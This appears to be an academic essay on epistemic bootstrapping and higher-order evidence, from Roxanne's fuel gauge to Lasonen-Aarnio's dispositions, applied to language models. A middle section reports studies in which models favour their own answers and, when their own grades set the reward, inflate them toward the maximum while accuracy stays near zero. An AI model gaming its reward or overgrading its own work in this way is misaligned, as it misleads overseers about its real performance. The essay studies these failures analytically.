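Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked whether it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that it is right this time. After doing this every day for weeks, she has counted many successes and no failures, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

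Vogel used the example to argue against *reliabilism*, roughly the theory that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. On that theory, Roxanne knows each day how much fuel she has. She also knows what the gauge reads. Generalizing from many known cases is normally a good way to learn something, yet she has clearly learned nothing about the gauge.

Stewart Cohen raised a similar problem in 2002 for any theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know it is reliable. A table looks red to you, so you believe it is red. You also know how it looks, so you conclude that your color vision was accurate this time. You could do the same with the chairs and the curtains, and end up with apparently strong evidence that your color vision is reliable.

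Neither check can fail. Roxanne checks the gauge only against itself, so she would get a perfect score every day even if it were stuck. Because that score is equally likely whether or not the gauge works, it isn't evidence either way. Using only the gauge, she could still catch a fault if it read "full" after 300 miles without a refill. So relying on a method while testing it can be useful, if the method could fail the test.

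### Erasing self-doubt by counting successes

Roxanne has no particular reason to distrust her gauge, whereas the thinker in Elga's 2007 version of the problem starts with a definite view of how reliable she is. Suppose you consider a friend exactly as good a judge as you are, and the two of you answer a long series of questions without an answer key. If you may favor your own answer whenever you disagree, you can count each disagreement as a probable mistake by your friend. The disagreements alone will then give you good evidence that you are the better judge. Elga thought this absurd and concluded that you may not favor your own answer.

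Horowitz used the bootstrapping argument against level-splitting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, if Aisha may stay confident about her fuel despite the risk of hypoxia, she may do the same on a series of flights, or about a series of questions on one flight. She can then count each conclusion as a success and eventually dismiss the possibility that she was ever impaired. This would let her reason her way out of a warning that the level-splitter wanted her to take seriously.

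A model that counts its own answers as successes can quickly become confident that it is reliable. Suppose a model starts with a 10% credence that it is 95% accurate on a set of yes-or-no questions and a 90% credence that it is 50% accurate, no better than chance. It then answers ten of the questions and, without an answer key, counts all ten answers as correct. If errors are independent, ten real successes would be (0.95/0.5)¹⁰, or about 613, times as likely at 95% accuracy as at 50%. The model's odds that it is the more accurate kind therefore rise from 1:9 to about 68:1, which makes it 98.6% confident that it is reliable.

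The model has learned only what its own answers were. Its self-assessment implied that it would be right with probability (0.1 × 0.95) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.545, so without other evidence about a particular answer, it should have been 54.5% confident, much less than it was.

At that level of confidence, the model couldn't have bootstrapped. Its credence that it is reliable would rise from 10% to 17.4% if it learned that one answer was correct, and fall to 1.1% if it learned that the answer was wrong. Since it doesn't know which is true, it has to weight the two results by 0.545 and 0.455, which gives an average of exactly 10%. With 95% confidence in the answer, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the average is 16.6%. The table shows the result of repeating this for ten answers, one at a time.

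| Confidence in each answer | Credence in being reliable after one answer | After ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 54.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 16.6% | about 92% |
| 100% (every answer counts as a success) | 17.4% | 98.6% |

So accounting for the 5% chance that each answer is wrong hardly helps. The gain arises because the model's confidence is higher than the 54.5% that its self-assessment supported.

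### Replies on behalf of level-splitting

In *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson replies by defending some circular reasoning. He argues that a ban on circularity strict enough to rule out his view would lead to general skepticism. You can check your eyesight by touching things and your memory by reading your diary, but then you rely on your sense of touch, or on your memory of what the words mean. If every method needed support from another method before anyone could rely on it, nobody could rely on any method.

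This is a good reason not to require independent support for everything. But Aisha isn't just starting out, and she has specific evidence that this calculation is no better than a coin toss. Someone can hold that people may trust their reasoning by default and still deny that they may keep trusting it after such a warning, let alone use it to refute the warning.

A related reply is that bootstrapping is a problem for every theory, so it can't count against level-splitting in particular. If you may trust a source before you have checked it, Roxanne's reasoning seems acceptable. If you must check it first, you need a second source to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on.

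The reply is right about outright belief. Suppose a model thinks it equally likely that it is 99% accurate and that it is 85% accurate, so it expects to be right 92% of the time. If belief requires a credence of 90%, the model may believe each of its answers without level-splitting. But if it counts 50 such beliefs as 50 successes, it will become more than 99.9% sure that it is 99% accurate. Anyone who reasons with outright beliefs needs some limit on counting them as successes.

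When thinkers have credences, not all of them face this problem. The thinker in the first row of the table, whose confidence in each answer matches her expected accuracy, gains nothing by counting her answers, however many she counts. A level-splitter who is 95% confident can still gain by counting.

Another option is to keep the beliefs but bar the inference. Aisha may then be confident that she has enough fuel, but may not use that belief to assess her own reliability. This stops the runaway self-confidence, but it doesn't help the model in the illustration. By the addition rule, its ten answers at 95% confidence imply 9.5 expected successes, whereas its self-assessment implies 5.45. This contradiction exists before the model draws any conclusion about its record, so barring the inference doesn't remove it.

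To avoid it, the level-splitter can again say that the self-doubt concerns the soundness of the reasoning rather than the truth of the answers. If the model is 90% sure that its reasoning is impaired and still 95% confident in each answer, it has to expect its impaired reasoning to be right at least 94% of the time, even if its sound reasoning is always right. On those assumptions, a correct answer is very weak evidence of sound reasoning, and ten correct answers would raise the model's credence that it reasons soundly only from 10% to about 16%. A ban would then prevent little, but only because the model now thinks that impairment barely affects whether it gets things right. Aisha can't think this about hypoxia, since she knows that pilots at her altitude are right only half the time.

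The ban is easier to defend for outright beliefs, since the preface paradox gives some reason not to let people conjoin their beliefs. If Jackson and Tan are right that belief isn't a level of credence, the model could believe all ten answers while its credences stayed at 54.5%. But a claim that the model could use for everything except judging its own record would be a little closer to a working hypothesis, and not quite the unconditional premise that Agolli takes a belief to be.

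### Judging reliability independently

Critics of level-splitting prefer to stop the process earlier by not letting the thinker keep her excess confidence. Christensen explains why with a disagreement over a logic puzzle much like the one about Karla, Kayla and the twins. Alison correctly works out that two premises entail a conclusion. Her friend Ben accepts both premises and has an excellent record with such puzzles, but he thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. Alison could argue that the premises are true, that the conclusion follows from them, and that Ben must therefore be wrong this time.

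Her argument is valid, and nobody disputes its premises. Adding facts about Ben's skill at logic doesn't make it invalid, so if Alison may use it, she can dismiss him however good his record is, which is bootstrapping in a single step. Christensen concludes that she has to judge how likely each of them is to be mistaken without relying on the reasoning that Ben has called into question, a requirement philosophers call *Independence*.

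The same argument would be fine if Ben had never heard the premises and doubted the conclusion only because he knew that such things are usually false. His doubt would then be ordinary evidence, and Alison could dismiss it by pointing to her premises, which outweigh it. Independence explains the difference, because in this version Ben hasn't raised any doubt about her reasoning.

Independence specifies what Alison should leave out, but not how confident she should be. Under Roger White's *Calibration Rule*, if you draw a conclusion from some evidence, your credence in it should equal your prior expected reliability about the matter. White derived the rule from Elga's view of disagreement in order to examine it. He points out that the evidence itself doesn't help determine the credence. In the illustration, the rule gives 54.5% for every answer, so the model can't bootstrap.

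Christensen describes someone who knows that a drug leads her to wrong conclusions in 20% of puzzles like Alison's, and he thinks she should be about 80% confident of her answer. But he also shows that a warning needn't lower confidence. If a forecaster planning a picnic estimates a 60% chance of rain, then learns that wishful thinking often distorts her forecasts, she should raise her estimate. A single figure for reliability can't represent this kind of bias.

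Sliwa and Horowitz refine White's rule so that the evidence matters again. The exhausted residents Nora and Tom both chose 100 micrograms, and each was 60% likely to choose correctly. White's rule makes both of them 60% confident in 100 micrograms, even though Tom misread his chart, which supports 50. Sliwa and Horowitz's principle, Evidential Calibration, assigns the 60% to the dose that each resident's chart actually supports, so Nora should be 60% confident in 100 micrograms and Tom in 50.

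This avoids rewarding Tom for his mistake, and it still prevents bootstrapping, because neither resident may be more confident than their reliability warrants. But Tom can't follow it just by correcting the judgment he made, since he would have to know that he had misread the chart. Sliwa and Horowitz's view therefore shares some of the difficulty that Weatherson's critics find in his external standard, although a mistake about the chart does less damage when nobody may be more than 60% confident.

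Independence can also answer the charge of skepticism, depending on how one states it. Katia Vavova and Christensen distinguish two versions. The first requires you to revise a belief if you lack good independent reason to trust it, and hardly any beliefs would survive that requirement. The second requires revision only if you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. Aisha's altimeter gives her such a reason, and a model's record of wrong answers is one too. Roxanne has none, so the second version doesn't explain what is wrong with her reasoning. Explaining that requires another principle, such as the one that a test must be able to fail.

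### What the repair costs

Independence requires people to set aside evidence they still have. Thomas Kelly objects that this makes rationality too easy, since someone could botch her reasoning completely, adjust her confidence in response to a warning, and then count as rational despite her earlier mistakes. Christensen replies that she has responded properly to only part of her evidence, and that someone who got every step right is still more rational.

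Setting evidence aside also conflicts with the standard way of updating credences. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield compares the pilot with someone who is 50% sure that the wall in the next room is red. When he goes in, the wall looks red, so he becomes more confident. He then learns that his color vision is right about such walls only half the time, and his credence returns to 50%. Conditionalizing gives this result because his evidence is how the wall looks, and he would have agreed beforehand that looking red is no evidence of being red if his vision is no better than chance.

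The pilot's case is different because, before takeoff, she should think that how likely she is to have enough fuel depends on the dials, whatever happens to her brain later. The plan she should then expect to make her most accurate is to believe what the dials support, even if she gets a hypoxia warning. When she gets a warning and goes back to 50%, she departs from that plan.

A model has this drawback only if it has something like the dials to set aside, such as a leaflet that a user has pasted in. If it only recalls an interaction, its situation is closer to that of the man looking at the wall, and it can take its record into account and still update in the ordinary way.

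The Calibration Rule also gives the wrong figure when one answer is much more likely than the other to begin with. Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2021 that an estimate of one's reliability has to take such *base rates* into account. Schoenfield gives the formula for a source that is right with probability *r* whichever answer is true. If your credence in a claim was *p* before the source endorsed it, it should now be

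*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)].

When *r* is 0.5, this equals *p*. A pilot who was 80% confident before she reasoned and then learns that her reasoning was no better than chance should go back to 80%, not 50%.

For the drug model the difference could be large. Suppose only 10% of the pairs of medicines that users ask about are dangerous together, and the model is right about 60% of the dangerous pairs and 60% of the safe ones. When it answers "dangerous", the formula gives a credence of 0.06/0.42, or about 14%, that it is right. When it answers "safe", the figure is about 93%. White's rule, with 60% as the model's overall reliability, gives 60% for either answer, which is correct on average but badly wrong in each case. (A 14% chance of a dangerous interaction may still be worth a warning.) Elga's own formula can avoid this error because it makes your confidence depend on whatever you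 have learned about the circumstances, which can include the answer you gave.

Someone also has to decide which of the model's track records to use. A model that is right about 60% of drug interactions might be right about 70% of those between common medicines and 50% of those between new ones. If the question concerns two common medicines, 70% looks like a better estimate of its reliability than 60%. But if the class of interactions were narrowed until it contained only this pair, there would be no track record left to consult.

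Deciding what to set aside is hard because facts about the reasoning are often relevant to how reliable it is. A model can reasonably consider that a derivation has twelve steps, or that the question looks like a trick. Elga allows people to consider whether the reasoning invites a kind of mistake they are especially prone to. But if the model may also consider that the derivation is sound, it can repeat Alison's argument. Christensen admits that it is hard to say exactly what to set aside, and one piece of evidence can have some effects that should count and others that shouldn't.

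Finally, the repair may undermine itself. This worry led Elga to exempt his view of disagreement from its own requirements. If a calibrationist loses confidence in her theory because equally capable philosophers reject it, and then stops following it, she no longer has a reason to discount her original view. She then becomes confident in calibrationism again, and the disagreement again gives her a reason to doubt it.

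Besides Elga's exemption, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways out. Some philosophers say we should hold some attitude other than belief toward philosophical theories, so there is no belief for the disagreement to defeat. Christensen thinks the calibrationist should keep following the rule even while she doubts it. She doesn't go back and undo her earlier revisions, so the loop never starts. This involves some akrasia, since she will have credences whose rationality she doubts, but Christensen accepts that.

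This worry matters less for language models. When developers adjust a model's raw probabilities to match how often it has been right, the model follows something like a calibration rule, whether or not it believes the rule is correct.

### Models that grade and train on their own answers

Developers often use language models to grade answers, including the models' own, and sometimes use the grades for further training. This is the closest thing to bootstrapping in practice. The experiments below show that a model's approval of its own answers can do harm when nothing corrects it. But a model that approves its own mistakes may simply be overconfident, and the experimenters didn't test whether the models also judged themselves unreliable. The experiments therefore don't show that any model holds akratic beliefs.

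One experiment is close to Roxanne's procedure. *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of a set of Indian riddles. When the experimenters asked it whether each of its answers was correct, it accepted all the right ones but rejected only about 4% of the wrong ones. If it had graded itself by these verdicts, it would have scored about 97%. The answers it accepted were right about 40% of the time, compared with 39% for all its answers.

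Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven other models. The judges often preferred their own answers, but mostly with good reason. When exactly one of the two answers to a math problem was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when only the other model's answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time on math problems and 73% on a broad test of factual knowledge. Judges made this mistake less often when they reasoned at length before deciding.

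Much of this apparent favoritism probably comes from uncertainty about hard questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated experiments of this kind with a control. They took questions that a judge had got wrong and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. The judges often voted for the replacement too. On average, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, but some bias remained. On the factual test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, although this comes from only 50 questions.

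The control makes the bootstrapping problem look worse. A model can approve its own mistakes even without a bias toward its own answers. If it couldn't solve a problem, it may also be unable to recognize the solution, so removing its name from the answer won't make it a good check on itself.

The effects can grow when a model's verdicts also determine how it is trained. In *reinforcement learning*, developers adjust a model to make it more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. In one condition, the self-grade was the reward. In another, the models graded themselves in the same way, but the reward depended only on an external measure of accuracy.

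Africa and Ting also prove that inflated grades should be expected in the first condition. If a model can always give itself the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most some lower amount, then awarding itself full marks is the better policy whatever the quality of the work. This fits their results on summarizing news articles, where self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Llama's reward rose to around 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for models that had never graded themselves.

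Some of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence. Africa and Ting measured accuracy by how closely the wording of a summary matched a reference summary, so a good summary in different words could score low. The difference between the conditions is better evidence because both used the same measure. Inflation was much smaller where right and wrong were clear, at about 0.20 for classifying film reviews when self-grades were the reward. Mistral's accuracy in arithmetic also stayed at 0.75 while its self-grades were inflated. The study tested two fairly small models on three simple tasks, so larger models may behave differently.

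A model can also be trained on its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each math problem 32 times, treated its most common answer as correct, and rewarded every attempt that agreed with it. This worked surprisingly well at first. On two of the three training sets, the model improved about as much as one trained on the true answers. On the third and hardest set, it reached about 75% of the improved performance that true answers eventually gave, then collapsed, producing almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question.

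The model was doing better than ever by its own standard, because all its attempts agreed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that failed in the same way. It correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 as the maximum speed of a wheel, and received full reward both times. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that rewarding agreement with the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is true.

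Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent the collapse. They could stop training in time by monitoring accuracy on 1% of the problems, for which they had true answers. They could also take the majority answers from the original model, so that the answer key stayed fixed during training, or use only the easiest third of the problems. Only the first method needs an outside check, since they could also pick out easy problems by how often the model agreed with itself.

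These early gains complicate the comparison with Roxanne, who learns nothing from her gauge however long she watches it. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. Each training step combines the effects of many problems, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels therefore do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because their effects cancel. In the five models they tested, the majority answers changed the model in the same direction as the true answers, to within measurement error.

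They also deliberately reversed some of the true labels. Reversing up to 30% at random left the direction of training intact. In expectation, doing this to a fraction ε of the labels only shrinks each step to 1 − 2ε of its size, which is 40% when ε is 0.3. Reversing the same fraction by a common rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed the direction. Even without such a rule, training on true answers ended ahead of training on majority answers.

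So a model can improve by treating its own answers as correct, as long as its errors are scattered. But its agreement with itself doesn't measure how good it has become, as the collapsed models show. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail where errors are shared, as with widely held misconceptions. If the drug model has picked up a popular but false idea about how the liver breaks down medicines, it will get many different pairs wrong in the same way, and training on those answers would reinforce the mistake.

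## Whether keeping the belief shows a bad disposition

Even if a level-splitter can block bootstrapping, someone who stays confident after a credible warning still looks stubborn. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio agrees, although she thinks the belief may be justified or even amount to knowledge. She faults the believer's *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of situations. A person who keeps a well-supported belief despite a misleading warning would usually have done the same if the warning had been accurate.

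### Knowing something unreasonably

Lasonen-Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*, introduces the idea with a case about color. Suzy has good eyesight and sees a red object in ordinary light, so she knows that it is red. A reliable authority then tells her, wrongly, that trick lighting is making everything in the room look red. Most philosophers would say that she no longer knows the object is red, even if she still believes it.

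Lasonen-Aarnio asks what has gone wrong with Suzy's belief. On one popular theory, knowledge is *safe* belief, meaning the person couldn't easily have held a similar but false belief. Suzy's belief was safe before the authority spoke. If she simply keeps it, and wouldn't easily have settled on another color, it is hard to see why it should stop being safe.

Even if ignoring expert testimony is a bad method, a bad method can produce safe beliefs in the right surroundings. Suppose a faulty barometer is accurate only when the air pressure is low. Someone who uses it only high in the mountains, where the pressure couldn't easily be anything but low, can safely rely on it.

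Lasonen-Aarnio also distinguishes good methods from methods that are good to adopt. Consider the rule "believe what you see, even if you have evidence that your eyes are deceiving you". Anyone who follows it successfully will believe something true, because you can't see that an object is red unless it is red. But someone who adopts it will also tend to believe what she only seems to see. Evidence against one's eyesight is usually accurate, so she would do better to suspend judgment whenever she got such evidence. A *reasonable* person, in Lasonen-Aarnio's sense, manages her beliefs by policies that tend to produce knowledge and avoid error in normal conditions. Suzy is therefore unreasonable, but she still knows that the object is red.

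A mountaineer might similarly make the first ascent of a route on Annapurna by carrying no spare gas and turning back dangerously late. With a heavier bag, she couldn't have climbed the hardest part, so her recklessness helps explain her success. We can still criticize her recklessness if she wants to climb many more mountains.

Lasonen-Aarnio then has to explain why most people think Suzy has lost her knowledge. She answers that people ordinarily know things because they have formed their beliefs reasonably, so we treat reasonableness as a sign of knowledge and wrongly deny knowledge when reasonableness is missing. Some philosophers would reply that knowledge does require a general competence, and that Suzy shows none when she ignores the authority. Lasonen-Aarnio points out that one of them, Ernest Sosa, allows an archer's shot to be skillful even if it needed a gust of wind to reach the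 target. She thinks knowledge can depend on favorable circumstances in the same way.

### Ignoring an obvious reason

In her 2020 paper on akrasia, Lasonen-Aarnio applies this approach to people whose evidence supports a belief but misleadingly indicates that it doesn't. She thinks they can rationally follow their evidence on both questions, so she needs another explanation of why holding both resulting beliefs looks so bad.

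If your evidence doesn't support a belief, that is a conclusive reason to give up the belief, because no other evidence can outweigh it. The reason is also easy to recognize. Al might be excused for misjudging a complicated body of evidence. But if an omniscient being tells him that his evidence makes a claim unlikely, and he accepts this but keeps believing the claim, he doesn't have that excuse. An akratic person who is wrong that her evidence doesn't support her belief ignores only an apparent reason, but the same tendency would lead her to ignore a genuine one.

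Lasonen-Aarnio compares someone who keeps the belief to a lifeguard who has a realistic illusion of a swimmer drowning, believes it is real, and stays in her chair. Nobody drowns, but the lifeguard has shown that she is bad at her job. She can't be disposed to stay put only for illusions, because she can't tell them from real drownings.

The akratic person has no entirely good option, because giving up her belief would mean ignoring real evidence for it. This sounds like the dilemmas that Lasonen-Aarnio criticized in Christensen's work, but Christensen's requirements both apply to the person's credences, while Lasonen-Aarnio assesses the belief separately from the disposition behind it.

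### Which dispositions are feasible

Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat* (2021), explains how to tell a good disposition from a bad one. In her example, Lobelia is passing the time in a mountain hut in the Pyrenees by solving forensic puzzles. She works out, correctly and competently, that Penelope committed a crime. A friend who specializes in expedition medicine then tells her that she has hypoxia and that her reasoning is probably flawed, but Lobelia keeps her belief. The friend is mistaken, since people don't normally develop hypoxia at that altitude.

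We score her disposition by considering other fairly normal cases in which it would operate, such as those in which an expert gives her the same kind of warning. We count knowledge or true belief as a good outcome and false belief as a bad one, then average the values, giving more weight to more normal cases. Abnormal cases therefore matter little. For example, you couldn't tell a perfect replica of a tree from a real one, but that doesn't count against your ordinary beliefs about trees, because people don't normally put replicas outside windows. Accurate warnings from experts are more normal than misleading ones, so cases with accurate warnings get more weight.

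A disposition is bad only if it is worse, or significantly worse, than the best feasible alternative, so a low score alone is not enough. A disposition is *feasible* for someone if she could have manifested it in her situation, given how her mind works. An alternative must also lead to some attitude toward the question at issue. Lobelia, for example, could have been disposed to scratch her head, but that isn't an alternative to believing that Penelope did it.

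The best disposition would be to keep beliefs when warnings are misleading and give them up when warnings are accurate. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks this isn't humanly feasible, for the same reason that climbers learn to check their knots and harnesses every time. Double-checking only after making a mistake would be more efficient, but a climber would then have to respond to mistakes she hadn't noticed, often because she was exhausted, dehydrated or affected by the altitude.

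Lobelia can't do this either. If hypoxia had ruined her reasoning, it would still have seemed fine to her, and she would have kept her conclusion. The feasible alternative is to suspend judgment whenever she gets such a warning. She would sometimes lose knowledge this way but avoid many false beliefs.

Lasonen-Aarnio suggests that Lobelia might even come to know that her friend is wrong. Lobelia could reason that someone with hypoxia would be unlikely to identify the culprit, and that she has identified the culprit. This is a version of the bootstrapping inference. Lasonen-Aarnio can allow that it sometimes produces knowledge and still explain why people shouldn't reason this way, since Lobelia could use the same argument to defend a false conclusion. Critics who think the inference teaches Lobelia nothing are unlikely to accept this.

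In *The Good, the Bad, and the Feasible*, a book published under the shorter surname, Lasonen (2026) develops the approach into a general theory called *feasibilism*. According to feasibilism, people should manifest the best feasible dispositions "available to beings like us", in action as well as in belief. Lasonen applies a version centered on knowledge to problems in epistemology, including puzzles about higher-order evidence and defeat. In the book's second part, Lasonen defends the same framework in ethics.

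This brings Lasonen-Aarnio quite close to her critics. Christensen thinks that Lobelia should lose confidence, and Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that the best disposition open to Lobelia would have led her to suspend judgment. In the 2021 paper she suggests that assessments of dispositions capture much of what people mean by justification in a more subjective sense. Neither philosopher recommends a general habit of ignoring such warnings, but they still disagree about whether Lobelia knows that Penelope did it, and so about whether she would lose knowledge by heeding the warning.

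If the same limits apply to language models, this defense is of little practical help to the drug model. Its confidence might be justified on a particular occasion, but it would still have been better for the model to be disposed to take its judgment of its own unreliability into account.

### A signal that the self-assessment cannot use

What is feasible depends on the mind. Lasonen-Aarnio herself noted in 2010 that a being who could immediately intuit all mathematical truths would do well to believe whatever mathematical claims seemed obvious to it, although this would be a poor policy for us. Agolli argues that an artificial agent might be able to tell accurate warnings from misleading ones in a way that people can't.

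In Agolli's example, an agent examines a software library's code and soundly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but finds no specific error. The agent's *self-assessment*, Agolli's term for the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning. A developer could build in a rule, which Agolli calls the *veto*, that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects.

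He thinks the best case for the veto comes from Lasonen-Aarnio. If an agent can't tell which warnings are misleading, it has to either keep every conclusion it is warned about or give them all up, and giving them up works better if the warnings are usually right. But this argument needs a stronger assumption than hers, which is only that people can't perfectly distinguish accurate warnings from misleading ones. An agent that could distinguish them imperfectly might still do better than one that always deferred.

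Her argument also assumes that if people miss an error when they assess themselves, nothing else in them registers it. That may be false of a model. The process that determines whether a model keeps a challenged answer might use an internal signal that is unavailable to its self-assessment, such as a state that registers whether each step of an inference succeeded. Agolli calls an agent *dissociated* if such a signal carries information about whether the agent's reasoning was sound, and neither the signal nor evidence of how well it works is available to the agent's self-assessment. By sound reasoning he means a competent response to the available information, even if that information is misleading.

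To see what difference a signal could make, Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that an evaluator has warned about. The warning is accurate for the 900 that came from unsound reasoning and misleading for the other 100. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping an unsound one loses one point, and giving up a conclusion scores zero. The signal is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones.

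| What the agent does | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keeps a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

Lasonen-Aarnio's advice is clearly right when the agent lacks the signal, but deferring to every warning is no longer the best policy once the agent has it. An agent that follows the signal isn't stubborn, since it gives up 855 of the 900 unsound conclusions.

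### A reliable critic that should not overrule

If the self-assessment used only the evaluator's record, it would reject all 1,000 conclusions. Agolli then gives the self-assessment its own cue, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed inference. The self-assessment approves a conclusion when this cue is favorable and rejects it otherwise.

| Signal | Self-assessment | Sound conclusions | Unsound conclusions |
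|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is now right in 920 cases, because it approves 40 sound conclusions and rejects 880 unsound ones. But the veto makes a difference only when the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. This happens in 101 cases, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. With the veto, the agent keeps only 38 sound conclusions and one unsound one, so its score drops from 50 to 37.

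The figure of 920 is less impressive than it sounds, since rejecting every conclusion would be right 900 times. The example shows that a developer who knew only the self-assessment's record couldn't tell whether the veto would help. It doesn't show that a method with better overall accuracy can do worse when the two conflict, because the signal is also more accurate overall, giving the right result in 950 cases.

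Knowing how often the agent disagrees with its self-assessment wouldn't settle whether keeping the belief shows a bad disposition. Agolli describes two groups of 1,000 warned cases. In each group, the self-assessment rejects every conclusion and the agent keeps 140, of which 95 are sound in the first group and 45 in the second. Letting the self-assessment veto those conclusions lowers the first group's score from +50 to 0 and raises the second's from −50 to 0, although the frequency of conflict and the accuracy of the warnings are the same in both.

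In *Coherence as Competence*, another 2021 paper, Lasonen-Aarnio says that someone who does better by acting against her own judgment still manifests a bad disposition. Agolli replies that Lasonen-Aarnio calls this disposition bad because it operates indiscriminately, and that his agent's doesn't. Even among the conclusions that fail its self-assessment, the agent keeps 95% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones.

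One might also doubt that the agent accepts its own criticism. Lasonen-Aarnio discusses a version of Al who believes that he will pass an exam, and then comes to think this belief is irrational because of something a fortune teller said. A protective mechanism keeps this judgment from affecting his other beliefs or his actions. She questions whether the judgment is a belief at all, since beliefs normally have such effects. The self-assessment in Agolli's example is less isolated, because the agent uses it to decide which of the conclusions it keeps should be verified before it reports them.

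Whether the example supports level-splitting depends on whether the signal is part of the agent's evidence. If it is, the agent overlooked some of its evidence when assessing itself. A critic of level-splitting could say that the agent should keep its conclusion because all its evidence, including the warning, supports doing so. If the signal is only a reliable ability, the example is closer to what level-splitters defend, because the agent does well to keep a conclusion that conflicts with its own assessment of its evidence.

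The figures do not support very high confidence in either case. Only about 68% of the conclusions the agent keeps are sound, and the share falls to 56% among those its self-assessment rejects. Agolli notes that 56% may be too low for outright belief. When only one in ten of the conclusions that come with a warning is sound, the signal would have to be 171 times as common among sound conclusions as among unsound ones to justify 95% confidence.

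### How strong the signal must be

The strength of a signal can be expressed as a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely the signal is when the reasoning is sound as when it is unsound. Suppose that a proportion π of the warned conclusions are sound, that keeping a sound one is worth *v*, and that keeping an unsound one costs *w*. Following the signal is better than giving up every conclusion only if the likelihood ratio is greater than

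(1 − π)*w* / (π*v*).

In Agolli's example, π is 0.1 and the values are equal, so the threshold is 9. His signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19.

The result reverses when the signal is too weak. If the signal were present for 80% of sound conclusions and 20% of unsound ones, its likelihood ratio would be only 4. The agent would keep 80 sound conclusions and 180 unsound ones, for a score of −100, so it would do better to give up every conclusion. If the signal were present for 90% of sound conclusions and 10% of unsound ones, the score would be 0.

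Higher stakes can also reverse the result. If the penalty for keeping an unsound conclusion were three points, the threshold would rise to 27, and even Agolli's strong signal would produce a score of −40. For a climber, a fall is so much worse than a lost minute that she could reasonably skip checking her knots only if her sense that they were fine were almost infallible.

The threshold is also higher if the self-assessment carries useful information of its own. In Agolli's second table, the self-assessment rejects 60 sound conclusions and 880 unsound ones, so a signal needs a likelihood ratio above 880/60, or about 14.7, to justify keeping any of the rejected conclusions. If the signal's ratio among these cases were 12, an agent that used it to keep 57 of the sound conclusions would also keep about 70 of the unsound ones. Such a signal might be worth following if the agent knew only that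 it had received a warning, but it is too weak to override this self-assessment.

All these figures are stipulated, and Agolli doesn't claim that any existing model is dissociated. The experiments described earlier measured correctness, not soundness. None showed that a signal of soundness still guides a model after a credible warning, or that the model can't use that signal when assessing itself.

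Another reason for caution is that whatever impairs a model's reasoning may also impair the signal, just as altitude can affect both how well a climber ties knots and how well she judges them. A signal that works well in ordinary conditions might therefore fail when warnings are accurate.

### Records checked against the facts

One way to find out is to check independently how often the conclusions the agent kept after warnings were sound. If the self-assessment were based partly on this record, it would support all the conclusions the agent keeps in Agolli's example, because even the disputed ones are more likely sound than not. The akrasia would disappear, and the agent would keep the same conclusions as before.

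This wouldn't be bootstrapping, because someone would have compared the agent's conclusions with the facts. Roxanne, who checked her fuel gauge only against itself, could likewise learn that it was reliable if a mechanic measured the fuel in her tank every day.

However, the record has to come from cases in which the model's self-assessment rejects its answer. Success on ordinary questions, or after warnings in general, doesn't show how well the model does in those cases. Agolli proposes tests that vary the accuracy of the warnings separately from how reliable and how assertive their source is. Even then, a small sample could mislead. A fair coin would land heads at least 57 times in 101 tosses about 12% of the time, so checking one batch of disputed conclusions like Agolli's wouldn't show that the agent did better than chance.

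### A warning about one answer and a standing error rate

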